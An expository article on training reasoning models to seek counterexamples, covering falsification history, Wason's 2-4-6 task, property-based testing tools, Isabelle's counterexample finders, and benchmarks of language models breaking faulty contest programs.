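# Training Reasoning Models to Try to Disprove Their Own Claims

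## What it means to try to disprove a claim

Trying to disprove a claim means looking for a counterexample before accepting it. A mathematician who suspects that a formula holds for all whole numbers tests it on numbers where it seems likely to fail before trying to prove it. A programmer tests a new sorting routine on an empty list or a list of identical entries. Computer scientists have built programs that search for counterexamples automatically, and researchers have more recently tried to train reasoning models to do the same. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate working before they answer. They now write proofs and software in large amounts, and if a model accepts a false claim early, everything it builds on that claim can be wrong.

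### One counterexample against any number of passed tests

The claims discussed here are universal, meaning they cover every case of some kind. An example is "This function returns a sorted list, whatever list it receives." In mathematics, a conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved or disproved. It usually has an "if" part, which states its assumptions, and a "then" part, which states its conclusion. A counterexample is a case that meets every assumption but violates the conclusion.

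Evidence for such a claim and evidence against it have very different weight. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power, so that a fifth power would need at least five others. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries. Then Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, ended it with one line from a computer search:

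27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, as anyone with a calculator can confirm. Earlier failures to find an exception, however many, are not evidence against this one.

Passing many tests does not prove a general claim. Pólya's conjecture is that, for any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). The conjecture first fails at a limit of 906,150,257, so someone who checked the first 900 million limits would have found no exception.

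The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that "All As are X" means the same as "No A is not-X". A single A that is not X therefore contradicts the claim, while even a long list of As that are X doesn't rule out an exception.

If a claim covers a finite number of cases, a tester can prove it by checking every one, but there are often too many to check. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and although each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that anyone who wants assurance has to reason about the program's internal structure. A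 tester can therefore refute a claim about a program without knowing how the program works, but can prove it that way only when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all.

But the refuting case must be genuine. Popper allowed that an observation may only appear to contradict a theory, for instance because of a measurement error. The corresponding mistake in mathematics is to use a case that breaks one of the claim's assumptions. Someone might try to disprove "every prime above 2 is odd" with the number 8, which is even but not prime, or the number 2, which is prime and even but not above 2. Each number is a witness, meaning a concrete object proposed as a counterexample but not yet checked, and each fails when checked. Rejecting the claim because of either one would be a false refutation, which is the rejection of a true claim.

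### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The best-known experiment on whether people look for refuting cases of their own accord is reported in psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the triple 2-4-6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down triples of their own, each with a reason for choosing it, and after each one Wason told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

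Suppose a student guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12. This is a positive test, meaning that it tries a case that should fit if the guess is right. The answer is yes, but it would be yes under both the guess and the true rule. The same is true of 14-16-18 and every other triple that fits the guess, so the student could keep running such tests indefinitely without discovering that the guess is wrong.

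Now suppose the student tries 1-2-3. This is a negative test, a case that should not fit the rule if the guess is right. The answer is yes again, which disproves the guess. The triple 6-4-2 is also a negative test, but it would not disprove the guess, because the answer is no, as the student expected. Wason pointed out that only a triple that fits the true rule and violates the guess can eliminate a guess of this kind.

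Six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, and ten of those got it right at the next attempt. Nine announced two or more wrong rules, and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

Wason also compared how the students had tested their rules, dividing the number of triples incompatible with a student's stated reasons by the number compatible with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 among those whose first announcement was wrong. The six also tried more triples before their first announcement, 8.0 on average against 3.68. Telling students they were wrong did not always help. One 19-year-old first announced that each number is two more than the last. Her next three announcements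 were nearly the same rule in different words: that the middle number is the mean of the other two, that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and that one adds the same number each time. She announced the correct rule on her fifth attempt, after 17 minutes.

Only six students found the rule at once, and Wason acknowledged that practice with number-series puzzles, which are supposed to have a single correct continuation, may have led the others to expect only one possible answer. Still, those six were the ones who had tried to disprove their guesses.

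### Why a negative test is not always the right one

It is tempting to conclude that a good tester prefers negative tests. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this does not follow. Which kind of test can refute a guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, and Wason had picked a rule for which only negative tests work. There are five possible relations. With the guess still "even numbers rising by two", they come out as follows, in roughly the compact form that Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, gave them:

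| The guess, compared with the true rule | Example of such a true rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower (Wason's case) | Any increasing triple | No | Yes: 1-2-3 fits the rule |
| Broader | Even numbers rising by two, all below 20 | Yes: 30-32-34 does not fit | No |
| Overlapping | Increasing numbers, all below 20 | Yes: 30-32-34 does not fit | Yes: 1-2-3 fits |
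| No case in common | Three odd numbers | Yes: any positive test will do | Yes: 1-3-5 fits |
| Identical | Even numbers rising by two | No | No |

The fourth relation cannot arise in Wason's task, because 2-4-6 fits both the guess and the rule. Any of the others could, and the tester usually cannot tell which one has. A student whose guess was too broad and who made only negative tests would be as badly stuck as Wason's students were with their positive tests.

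Klayman and Ha also asked which kind of test is more likely to refute a hypothesis when its relation to the truth is unknown. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases have some property, and that a hypothesis also picks out 100 cases, of which 60 are correct. The hypothesis then wrongly includes 40 cases and wrongly omits 40. A positive test, drawn from the 100 it picks out, refutes it with probability 40/100. A negative test, drawn from the other 900, refutes it with probability 40/900, or about 4%. In general, if a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really have the property, and that share of all cases is p, then positive tests are (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute it as negative ones. Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute it whenever p is less than one half. Klayman and Ha argue that most real questions concern properties this uncommon. For example, few people have any given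 disease, and looking for cases among people not thought to be at risk is slow.

They also describe an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that supports the same point with human subjects. Tweney's group kept Wason's rule but labelled increasing triples DAX and all others MED, instead of "yes" and "no". People did much better on this version while making even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on each, so they still explored both triples that fit Wason's rule and triples that didn't.

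"Seeking disconfirmation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean testing cases where the hypothesis predicts the answer is no, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Popper recommended only the second.

Wason's students had to find a rule that covered exactly the right triples, so a guess could fail by covering too much or too little. A mathematical conjecture of the form "if A, then B" can fail only through a case that has A and lacks B. Every useful test is therefore a positive one, made where the conjecture predicts success, and the tester's skill lies in choosing the case. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. Someone who works through the numbers in order gets forty primes in a row, from n = 0 to n = 39, and may well stop there. A tester looking for a value that has a factor would try n = 41 straight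 away, because all three terms are then multiples of 41, and would get 1,763, which is 41 × 43.

### Skill and habit

The skill of finding a counterexample when asked is different from the habit of looking for one unasked. At the end of his paper, Wason similarly distinguished the capacity to think critically from the readiness to do so, and suggested that readiness depends on more than intelligence. In *Beyond Abilities*, Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993) made the distinction into a general theory, in which good thinking requires an ability, an inclination to use it, and a sensitivity to the occasions that call for it.

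Wason's data suggest that people can know how to test a guess and still not do it. The ten students who found the rule after one wrong announcement could evidently test a guess properly, and did so once they learned that their confidence was misplaced. The behavior of the nine who went on to announce more wrong rules is harder to interpret. Perhaps they did not know how to refute a guess, or perhaps they knew but found it easier to ask the experimenter. Wason thought the second explanation rather unlikely, but his experiment could not show which was right.

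Experimenters can get closer to an answer with language models, because they can show a model the same material twice and change one thing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate for errors in the model's reply to the success rate for errors in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could evidently correct many of the errors that they left uncorrected in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

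I would not want to lean on that figure alone, someone might object, and the objection has force: Tsui planted most of these errors.

Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct in their own work, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, it is unclear whether the models lacked the habit or the skill. Correcting an error already on the page is also easier than searching for a counterexample that may not exist. Jhaveri and colleagues provide more direct evidence from language models playing versions of Wason's game, where instructions to test more widely raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

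A model may know how to construct counterexamples but not be in the habit of looking for them, plausibly because of the material it learns from. Published proofs and model answers mostly show the finished argument and leave out the cases the writer tried first. When a textbook exercise begins "prove that", the student can assume the statement is true. From such material, a model can learn what a counterexample is and how to construct one on request without ever seeing anyone stop to look for one. A model could also search constantly for counterexamples but check the candidates badly, which would produce false refutations.

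### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses that developers have collected for a set of prompts. For a reasoning model, each response includes the working as well as the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each piece of the example response more probable, given the prompt and the pieces before it. The model learns the habits that the examples show and tends not to learn others. Tsui counted words that often mark a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several widely used training sets. The median example had none in the sets without reasoning traces, compared with 30 and 170 in two large sets that reasoning models had generated. Fine-tuning on just 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76.0%, so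 a modest number of examples can change a habit of this kind.

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward needs no example responses. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one. If the task is to refute a false conjecture, the program can check whether the model's proposed counterexample meets every assumption and violates the conclusion, and award 1 if it does and 0 if not. Training then makes higher-scoring attempts more probable. One common scheme has the model try each problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it needs some skill to begin with. The score applies to the whole attempt, so any step that tends to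 lead to success becomes more frequent, including a search for counterexamples that nobody requested. But if every statement in the training set is true, that search never finds a counterexample, and the reward does little to reinforce it.

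## How testing libraries and proof assistants made refutation automatic

Most of Wason's students announced their rule without first trying a triple such as 1-2-3. Programmers and mathematicians have the same weakness, so some of them state a general claim and have software search for counterexamples. Testing libraries look for inputs that make a program misbehave. Counterexample finders look for cases that make a stated theorem false, and they usually come as part of a proof assistant, a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step.

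### Properties and generators

An ordinary unit test checks one example, such as whether sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. The programmer has to think of the example, so unit tests tend to miss cases the programmer overlooked when writing the code. A property-based test states a rule for all inputs and checks it on many generated ones. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method with a Haskell library of about 300 lines.

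One of the paper's examples is a law about reversing lists. Joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. A programmer who forgets to swap the order might write the false law that reverse(xs + ys) equals reverse(xs) + reverse(ys). In the paper's sample run, QuickCheck refutes this law on the first attempt, with xs = [2] and ys = [−2, 1]. The left side is [1, −2, 2] and the right side is [2, 1, −2]. For the correct law, QuickCheck tries 100 random pairs of lists and reports that all passed.

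The random lists come from a generator, a piece of code that produces inputs of a given kind. QuickCheck supplies generators for common types such as numbers and lists, and programmers combine these to build their own. Claessen and Hughes describe a generator for branching trees that chooses a new branch twice as often as a leaf. Each branch needs two further trees, so the generator has only a 50% chance of ever finishing. To prevent this, they gave every generator a size limit, which starts small and grows as testing goes on.

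Hypothesis, the most popular library of this kind for Python, works similarly. The programmer writes a normal test function and adds a line above it naming the kind of input, such as "lists of integers". Hypothesis then runs the function on 100 random inputs by default and reports any failure.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that write property-based tests, uses a version of quicksort with one small mistake. Quicksort takes the first element of a list as its "pivot", sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and puts the pivot between them. The faulty version keeps only the elements strictly below or strictly above the pivot, so it loses any second copy of the pivot. Given [5, −2, 8, 5, 0], it returns [−2, 0, 5, 8], which is missing one 5.

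To catch this, the property must require that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The second requirement is easy to get slightly wrong. The sorting example on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation compares the set of input elements with the set of output elements, and sets ignore repetition, so the faulty quicksort would pass that test on every list of integers.

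A carelessly written property can also produce a false refutation. The Hypothesis tutorial tests a working sort on lists that may contain decimal numbers, and gets the counterexample [1.0, nan, 0]. The value nan means "not a number" and has no place in any ordering, so it isn't clear what sorting such a list would mean. The test was missing an assumption, and the tutorial fixes this by stopping the generator from producing nan.

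### Shrinking

Randomly generated inputs that fail a test usually contain irrelevant details. If a test fails on [5, −2, 8, 5, 0], a reader can't tell at a glance whether the cause is the negative number, the zero, the length or the repeated 5. QuickCheck's successors and Hypothesis therefore simplify a failing input before showing it, which programmers call shrinking. The tool makes a small change, runs the test again, and keeps the change if the test still fails.

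For the quicksort, shrinking might go like this. Removing the −2 leaves [5, 8, 5, 0], which still fails. So do [5, 5, 0] and then [5, 5], which the program returns as [5]. The program sorts [5] correctly, so the shrinker keeps both fives and tries smaller numbers. Lowering one five gives [0, 5], which passes because it has no duplicate. Lowering both gives [0, 0], which fails. No shorter list can fail, and there are no simpler numbers to try. Since the program returns [0, 0] as [0], the example suggests checking how it treats equal elements.

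In many libraries, programmers have to write shrinking code for each new type of data. A shrinker that changes the data directly can turn a valid failing input into one that breaks the test's assumptions and fails for an uninteresting reason. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain how Hypothesis avoids this. It records the random choices that the generator made, shortens that sequence or lowers values in it, and runs the generator again on the result. Every simplified input is therefore one that the generator could have produced, so if the generator makes only valid inputs, shrinking can't introduce an invalid one.

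MacIver and Donaldson's example is a program that crashes on lopsided trees. The generator builds each tree from a sequence of binary choices, 1 for a branch and 0 for a leaf. A sequence of 25 choices produced the first crash. Hypothesis cut it to 15 choices and then to 7 by replacing long stretches with shorter runs of zeros. It then swapped two choices to reach 1010100, a tree with three branches and four leaves, which was the simplest possible failure. In general, Hypothesis guarantees only that none of its own small changes would simplify the result further, and MacIver and Donaldson acknowledge that the method can be a fair bit slower than other libraries' shrinking.

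### How often random inputs miss a fault

If a random input exposes a fault with probability p, then n independent random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one input exposes the fault | Chance that 100 inputs all miss it | 200 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 82% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 37% |

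If each input has probability p of exposing a fault, a tester needs roughly 3/p inputs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, or about 3,000 for a fault that one input in a thousand exposes. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, which its documentation describes as a compromise for tests that run repeatedly as part of a larger suite. The documentation notes that uncommon bugs may be missed, and mentions new bugs in SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, that were found only after several million inputs.

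The value of p depends on the generator as much as on the fault. The faulty quicksort fails exactly when a list contains a repeated number. The simplest integer generator in Claessen and Hughes's paper draws from −20 to 20, and a list of five such numbers contains a repeat about 22% of the time, so a hundred such lists would almost certainly expose the fault. If the generator instead drew five numbers evenly from a range of a billion, with the same program and property, the chance of a repeat would be about one in 100 million, and a run of a hundred lists would have about a one in a million chance of exposing the fault.

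Random tests are more likely to miss errors when the claim being tested includes an assumption. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, assuming the list is already in order. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the disordered ones. All 100 tests passed, but when QuickCheck printed the list lengths, 49% of the lists were empty and 32% had one element. Only 19 tests used a longer list. Every list of length 0 or 1 is in order, but a random list of five different numbers has only a 1 in 120 chance of being in order, so discarding disordered lists removed most of the longer ones. Claessen and Hughes solved this by writing a generator that produces only ordered lists.

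Sometimes too few generated cases meet a property's precondition. QuickCheck then stops after 1,000 candidates by default and reports how many valid tests it ran, such as 64. The programmer decides whether that is enough.

### Quickcheck and Nitpick

The proof assistant Isabelle has counterexample finders because its users often try to prove false statements. Bulwahn (2013), in *Counterexample Generation for Higher-Order Logic Using Functional and Logic Programming*, reports that, in common experience, most conjectures are false as first stated. The cause is usually a typing error or a missing assumption, and sometimes a deeper flaw in the definitions. A failed proof attempt doesn't show that a statement is false, because the user may just not have found the proof.

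Isabelle's Quickcheck takes its name and original design from the Haskell library. It translates a conjecture into an ordinary program, which lets it run millions of tests within seconds. Bulwahn extended it from random testing to several other strategies, and compared them on the statement that if n ≤ m and m is at most the length of a list, then taking the first m elements and then the first n of those gives the same result as taking the first n directly.

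Three of the first four cases in random testing violate an assumption and so test nothing. Exhaustive testing works through all small cases in order, so it can't miss a small counterexample, but two of its first four cases also violate an assumption, and none of the four has a list longer than one element. Smart testing, as Bulwahn calls it, uses the definitions of the assumptions to build only cases that satisfy them.

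Symbolic testing leaves parts of a test case blank. It starts with n = 0 and does not specify m or the list, because taking no elements gives an empty list whatever they are. That one test covers infinitely many concrete ones. Next it tries n ≥ 1 with m = 0, which violates the assumption n ≤ m whatever the list contains, so it can discard all such cases at once. This helps most when an assumption rules out many cases. If a conjecture is about lists without repetitions, symbolic testing can reject every list that begins 1, 1 without filling in the rest.

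Quickcheck can test only what it can compute. For example, a program cannot establish that two functions are equal by running them if they are defined on infinitely many inputs (Murray, Andronick and Klein, 2013, lecture slides in *Advanced Topics in Software Verification*).

Nitpick, Isabelle's other main counterexample finder, instead restricts the objects in the conjecture to small finite sets and checks whether a counterexample exists there. *Picking Nits*, the tool's manual (Blanchette, 2025), illustrates this with the conjecture that every invertible function is onto. Here a function f is invertible if some function g satisfies g(f(x)) = x for every x, and onto if every element of the target set equals f(x) for some x.

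Nitpick tries sets of different sizes, by default up to ten elements. Take one possible input, b₁, and two possible outputs, a₁ and a₂. Each possible value of f and g becomes a yes-or-no question, such as whether f sends b₁ to a₁. The requirements become constraints on the answers: f has exactly one value for b₁, g undoes f, and f misses some output. Nitpick passes these constraints through a tool called Kodkod to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of answers that satisfies all of them. One such combination has f send b₁ to a₁ and g send both a₁ and a₂ to b₁, so g undoes f, but f sends nothing to a₂.

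There are ten billion functions from a ten-element set to itself. A SAT solver can search them without trying each one by working out what follows from a few of a function's values and ruling out large groups of functions together.

Bulwahn found that Nitpick can handle large abstract specifications on which Quickcheck soon fails. Quickcheck, however, can find errors in large programs, while Nitpick usually can't handle more than a few lines of code. Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, has a library called Plausible that is closer to QuickCheck. When a user calls it during a proof, it tests the current goal on random examples.

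### What a finite search cannot settle

Some false statements have no counterexample that a finite search could confirm. One example is the claim that above every whole number there is an even prime. The number 2 is a counterexample because no larger even number is prime, but a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on would never finish confirming this. Confirming it requires the argument that every larger even number is divisible by 2 and so is not prime.

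Nitpick has the same difficulty with infinite sets of numbers. It works with a finite portion, such as the numbers from 0 to 49, and treats everything beyond as unknown, so a statement can evaluate to true, false or unknown. Blanchette gives the false claim that some number n and its successor n + 1 are both even. Nitpick can confirm that no such n exists below 50, but it cannot check larger numbers, so it can only report a "potentially spurious" counterexample. When Blanchette restricts the claim to n ≤ 49, Nitpick refutes it.

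An assumption about all numbers causes trouble too. Making P false is enough to refute "if n + 1 differs from n for every n, then P", where P can be any statement. But Nitpick can't produce a confirmed counterexample, because it can never establish that the assumption holds for every n. The manual also has an example where Nitpick finds nothing at all when given the absurd claim that every property holds of the function that adds 1 to a number. On the numbers from 0 to k, adding 1 to k gives a number outside the set, so the function is never fully defined and every statement about it comes out as unknown.

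Nitpick avoids false refutations by treating these cases as unknown. As a result, "no counterexample found" can mean either that it searched thoroughly or that it could not evaluate the claim at all.

### A hint for Euler's conjecture

A search may have no practical chance of finding a counterexample, even one that is easy to check. In 2018 Angeliki Koutsoukou-Argyraki asked the Isabelle mailing list whether Isabelle's tools could rediscover Lander and Parkin's counterexample to Euler's conjecture. The answer depended on how much of the solution the user supplied (Nipkow and Koutsoukou-Argyraki, 2018).

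Quickcheck and Nitpick both failed to find a counterexample to the full statement that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. Without the requirement that the numbers be positive, both found one immediately. Quickcheck gave five zeros, and Nitpick gave −1, −1, 1, 1 and 0. Neither refutes Euler's conjecture, which concerns positive numbers.

Blind guessing fails because solutions are so rare. There are 144⁵, or about 62 billion, ways to choose five numbers from 1 to 144. Only 24 of them are solutions, and those are the same solution with its four left-hand terms in different orders. A random guess succeeds about once in 2.6 billion attempts, even if the tester already knows to stop at 144.

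Koutsoukou-Argyraki then filled in every number except the 27. The tools still missed it at their default settings, even though she had specified that it lay between 26 and 28. Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's main developers, replied that this version was easy if Quickcheck was set to try 1,000 random values of size up to 100. The search still worked with two numbers missing, but with three there were too many possibilities. Nipkow also wrote a small program that searched systematically instead of at random. It found the four terms in two minutes when given 144⁵ as the target, and in four hours when it had to try 1⁵, 2⁵, 3⁵ and so on as targets.

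A general-purpose finder can also surprise its users. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, reported in the discussion that Quickcheck at its default settings couldn't find a right-angled triangle with whole-number sides. Nitpick, which seemed less suited to arithmetic, found one with sides 3, 4 and 5.

### Checking without being asked

Users can call these tools by typing a command after a statement, but some also run automatically. According to a message from Blanchette to the Isabelle mailing list, Quickcheck does so by default, and users can turn on an automatic mode for Nitpick, as he had done for years. Nitpick then runs on every new theorem. A user who states something false may see a counterexample before starting the proof.

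Automatic modes run a counterexample finder without the user having to decide to. A mathematician who has to call the finder will do so only when something seems wrong, whereas the automatic modes also test the statements people feel sure of and are least likely to check.

Developers could run the search every time because they limited how much computation it used. According to *more on automatically tried tools*, a 2013 addition to the Isabelle editor's manual, each automatic tool runs for up to two seconds by default, after a one-second delay. Sledgehammer, which looks for proofs, stays off in this mode because it uses too much computation. Blanchette was also doubtful about a command called "try", which ran Quickcheck together with reduced versions of Nitpick and Sledgehammer. He and users reported that it needed so much processing power at once that computers overheated.

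To limit interruptions, Nitpick's automatic mode leaves out potentially spurious counterexamples. A small counterexample often indicates how to repair the theorem, whereas a warning that it "may be false" would leave the user to work out why.

One of Blanchette's examples is the conjecture, roughly, that if a set A has any elements, then "the element of A" belongs to A. Nitpick finds a counterexample in under a second, with three objects, two of them in A. The phrase "the element of A" has no definite meaning when A has two elements, so it can refer to the third object. This points to the missing assumption that A has exactly one element. With that assumption added, Nitpick finds no counterexample in sets of up to 50 elements, and Sledgehammer finds a proof.

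### Evidence that it helps

The developers of these tools think highly of them. *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* (Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, 2011) says that the tools, along with a new proof format and interface, had radically transformed the experience of using Isabelle. The slides by Murray and colleagues quote a user who had spent five to ten minutes on a goal that seemed certain to be a theorem, until Nitpick refuted it within seconds. *Nitpick* (Blanchette and Nipkow, 2010) reports a more systematic test, which ran the tool and its competitors on Isabelle theories and on TPTP, a standard collection of problems for theorem provers. Nitpick generated more counterexamples than other finders for the same kind of logic, but the test didn't measure how much work it saves its users.

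Researchers have measured the effectiveness of property-based testing mostly through mutation testing. They make small changes to a working program, such as replacing "at least" with "equal to", and count how many of the altered versions, or mutants, the tests detect. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the simple example of an absolute value function, which returns x unchanged when x ≥ 0 and reverses its sign otherwise. A mutant replaces x ≥ 0 with x = 0, so that 5 becomes −5. A unit test that checks only the absolute value of 0 still passes, but a property-based test that tries positive numbers detects the change.

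Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and applied mutation testing to 40 projects. On average, each property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Three simple kinds of test, which look for exceptions (errors that halt the program), check whether a collection contains an item, or check the type of a result, were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests. Of the mutants that random inputs exposed, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs. This suggests that a short search finds most of the mutants that random inputs can expose, although the percentage excludes mutants that no input exposed.

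The ratio of 50 compares one test with another, and a property-based test normally runs on many inputs. A team with good unit tests can't infer from it how much they would gain by adding properties. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) addresses that question on a much smaller scale, with 366 mutants of four program modules. The property-based tests again detected far more mutants per test, between 6 and 33 times as many, but they caught only three mutants that the existing hand-written tests had missed. In one module the property-based tests detected 26% of the mutants and the hand-written ones 76%. A few properties can apparently replace many examples, but adding them may find few new bugs when the examples have already been written.

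Developers' own accounts are more favourable. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial trading firm that uses the method heavily. In ten of them, developers described bugs that property-based tests had found and other methods had not. Most interviewees were experienced users, and the researchers looked for critics but found only two, so the interviews can't show how often people try the method and give it up.

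### Why programmers still find it hard

Isabelle can test a theorem automatically because the user has already stated the general claim in a form that a computer can read. Most programs come with no such statement, so someone has to decide what should be true of every output, and this takes much of the effort. In 16 of the 30 interviews, developers said that writing properties slowed them down, and one thought the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test.

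They got around this by using the method where a property was easy to find. The most common choice, in 17 interviews, was to compare a program with another implementation of the same function, such as a slow but obviously correct version. Eleven mentioned "round trips", in which encoding data and then decoding it should return the original. Developers at Jane Street also kept the tests fast, with time limits from 50 milliseconds to 30 seconds, and many ran them after each edit.

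Generators were the other obstacle. Seventeen interviews mentioned inputs that must satisfy some condition, and random generation will almost never produce a valid postal address, for example. Programmers outside Jane Street also have trouble with generators. In *Property-based testing in Python*, de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026) examined 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow and found that 37% were about generating data. They also cite a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers, in which 4% said they used Hypothesis and 53% said they used pytest, the most popular testing framework.

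Hypothesis comes with a tool called Ghostwriter that writes simple property-based tests from templates. De Oliveira and colleagues checked whether it could produce 203 tests from real projects, all of kinds it is supposed to support. It could produce 18% of them without help and another 30% with manual changes, but not the remaining 52%.

Once the tests pass, few people look at them again. In 11 of the Jane Street interviews, developers admitted that they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective, and some had stopped improving a property after it caught a couple of bugs. Seven described checking their tests by deliberately putting bugs into the code to see whether the tests would fail. Another developer recalled a bug that had reached published code despite a property-based test for it, because the generator had never produced the case the developer had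 in mind.

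## Measuring the skill and the habit before training

Researchers test language models with claims already known to be false, much as some of the Jane Street developers checked their tests by planting known faults. If they tell the model that a claim is false and ask for a counterexample, they measure its skill at constructing one. If they ask it to prove the claim without warning it that the claim is false, the result also depends on whether it has the habit of looking for counterexamples. Anyone planning to train a model needs both measurements first, because a model that can't construct counterexamples needs different training from one that can but rarely does so unasked.

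### Breaking a faulty program

On the programming-contest site Codeforces, contestants can "hack" each other's programs by supplying an input that makes one fail. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test of skill called REFUTE. Each of its 324 tasks pairs a contest problem with a contestant's program that gives wrong answers. The model has to write a script that prints an input on which the program fails. A checker confirms that the input obeys the problem's limits, then compares the program's output with that of a correct solution, so scoring needs no human or language-model judge.

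One of their examples is a program that chooses items to carry, trying to maximize their total value within a weight limit. It always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. Suppose the limit is 9 kg, and the items are one worth $8 that weighs 7 kg and three worth $3 each that weigh 3 kg each. The program takes the $8 item and has 2 kg left, too little for another item. The three smaller items would have been worth $9. Noticing that the program ignores unused capacity helps in finding this input.

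Sinha and colleagues chose faults that are hard to expose. They preferred submissions that had passed all the organisers' tests and failed only when another contestant hacked them. They also had a language model write random tests from the problem statement alone, and threw out the 58 programs that failed those tests within a minute.

In February 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini (high), broke 8.6% of the programs with a plain prompt and 8.9% when the prompt included three worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 broke 5.8%, or 8.6% when it could run code before answering. Giving o3-mini a correct solution to the problem raised its score only to 9.3%.

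Sinha and colleagues contrast these scores with the share of the same problems that o3-mini could solve, which they estimate at 48.7% from the model's contest rating. By the usual formula, a contestant rated r solves a problem rated p with probability 1/(1 + 10^((p − r)/400)). For o3-mini, rated 2130, that is 50% on a problem rated 2130 and 9% on one rated 2530, and 48.7% is the average over the benchmark's problems. The contrast is probably less dramatic than it looks, because the problems are ordinary for their level but the faults were selected for subtlety over several rounds. A model could therefore be fairly good at finding typical bugs and still do badly on REFUTE.

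A single prompt can understate what a model is able to do, because the result also depends on the method the model uses. Sinha and colleagues noticed that models rarely generated lots of inputs and compared results, as human contestants often do, so they told the models to write a random input generator and a slow but simple solution to compare against. The overall score for o3-mini barely changed, at 8.3%, but the programs it broke included some, amounting to 6% of the set, that it had failed to break in all its earlier attempts. On average, 35% of all tasks in these searches ended with a bad witness, an input that didn't break the program, usually because the model's own simple solution was wrong.

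### Later scores, and a counterexample to an open question

REFUTE's first scores are now mainly of historical interest. A year later, *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task with programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed the official one. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of them and GPT-5-Mini broke 51.40%. The programs were different and the models had up to five turns, so these scores are not directly comparable with REFUTE's 9%. A comparison within *CodeHacker* is more informative, as DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.76% with its reasoning switched off.

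Models have also found previously unknown counterexamples. In October 2025 the mathematicians Paata Ivanisvili and Xinyuan Xie reported that GPT-5 Pro had found one when they asked it to look for counterexamples in a public list of open problems. The problem can be described as a vote. Five people vote yes or no at random, and each ballot has a 40% chance of being legible. Someone who sees only the legible ballots guesses the result. Under simple majority rule, the best possible guess is right 71.45% of the time. The open question was whether, when most ballots are illegible, any other balanced rule (one where yes and no are equally likely to win) makes the result easier to guess.

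GPT-5 Pro's answer amounts to giving two voters three votes each and the other three voters one vote each. The best guess is then right 71.51% of the time. The difference is tiny, but anyone can confirm it by working through the 32 ways of voting and the 32 possible sets of legible ballots. The mathematicians had asked for counterexamples, so the result is evidence of skill, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 Pro would have doubted the conjecture if they had asked for a proof.

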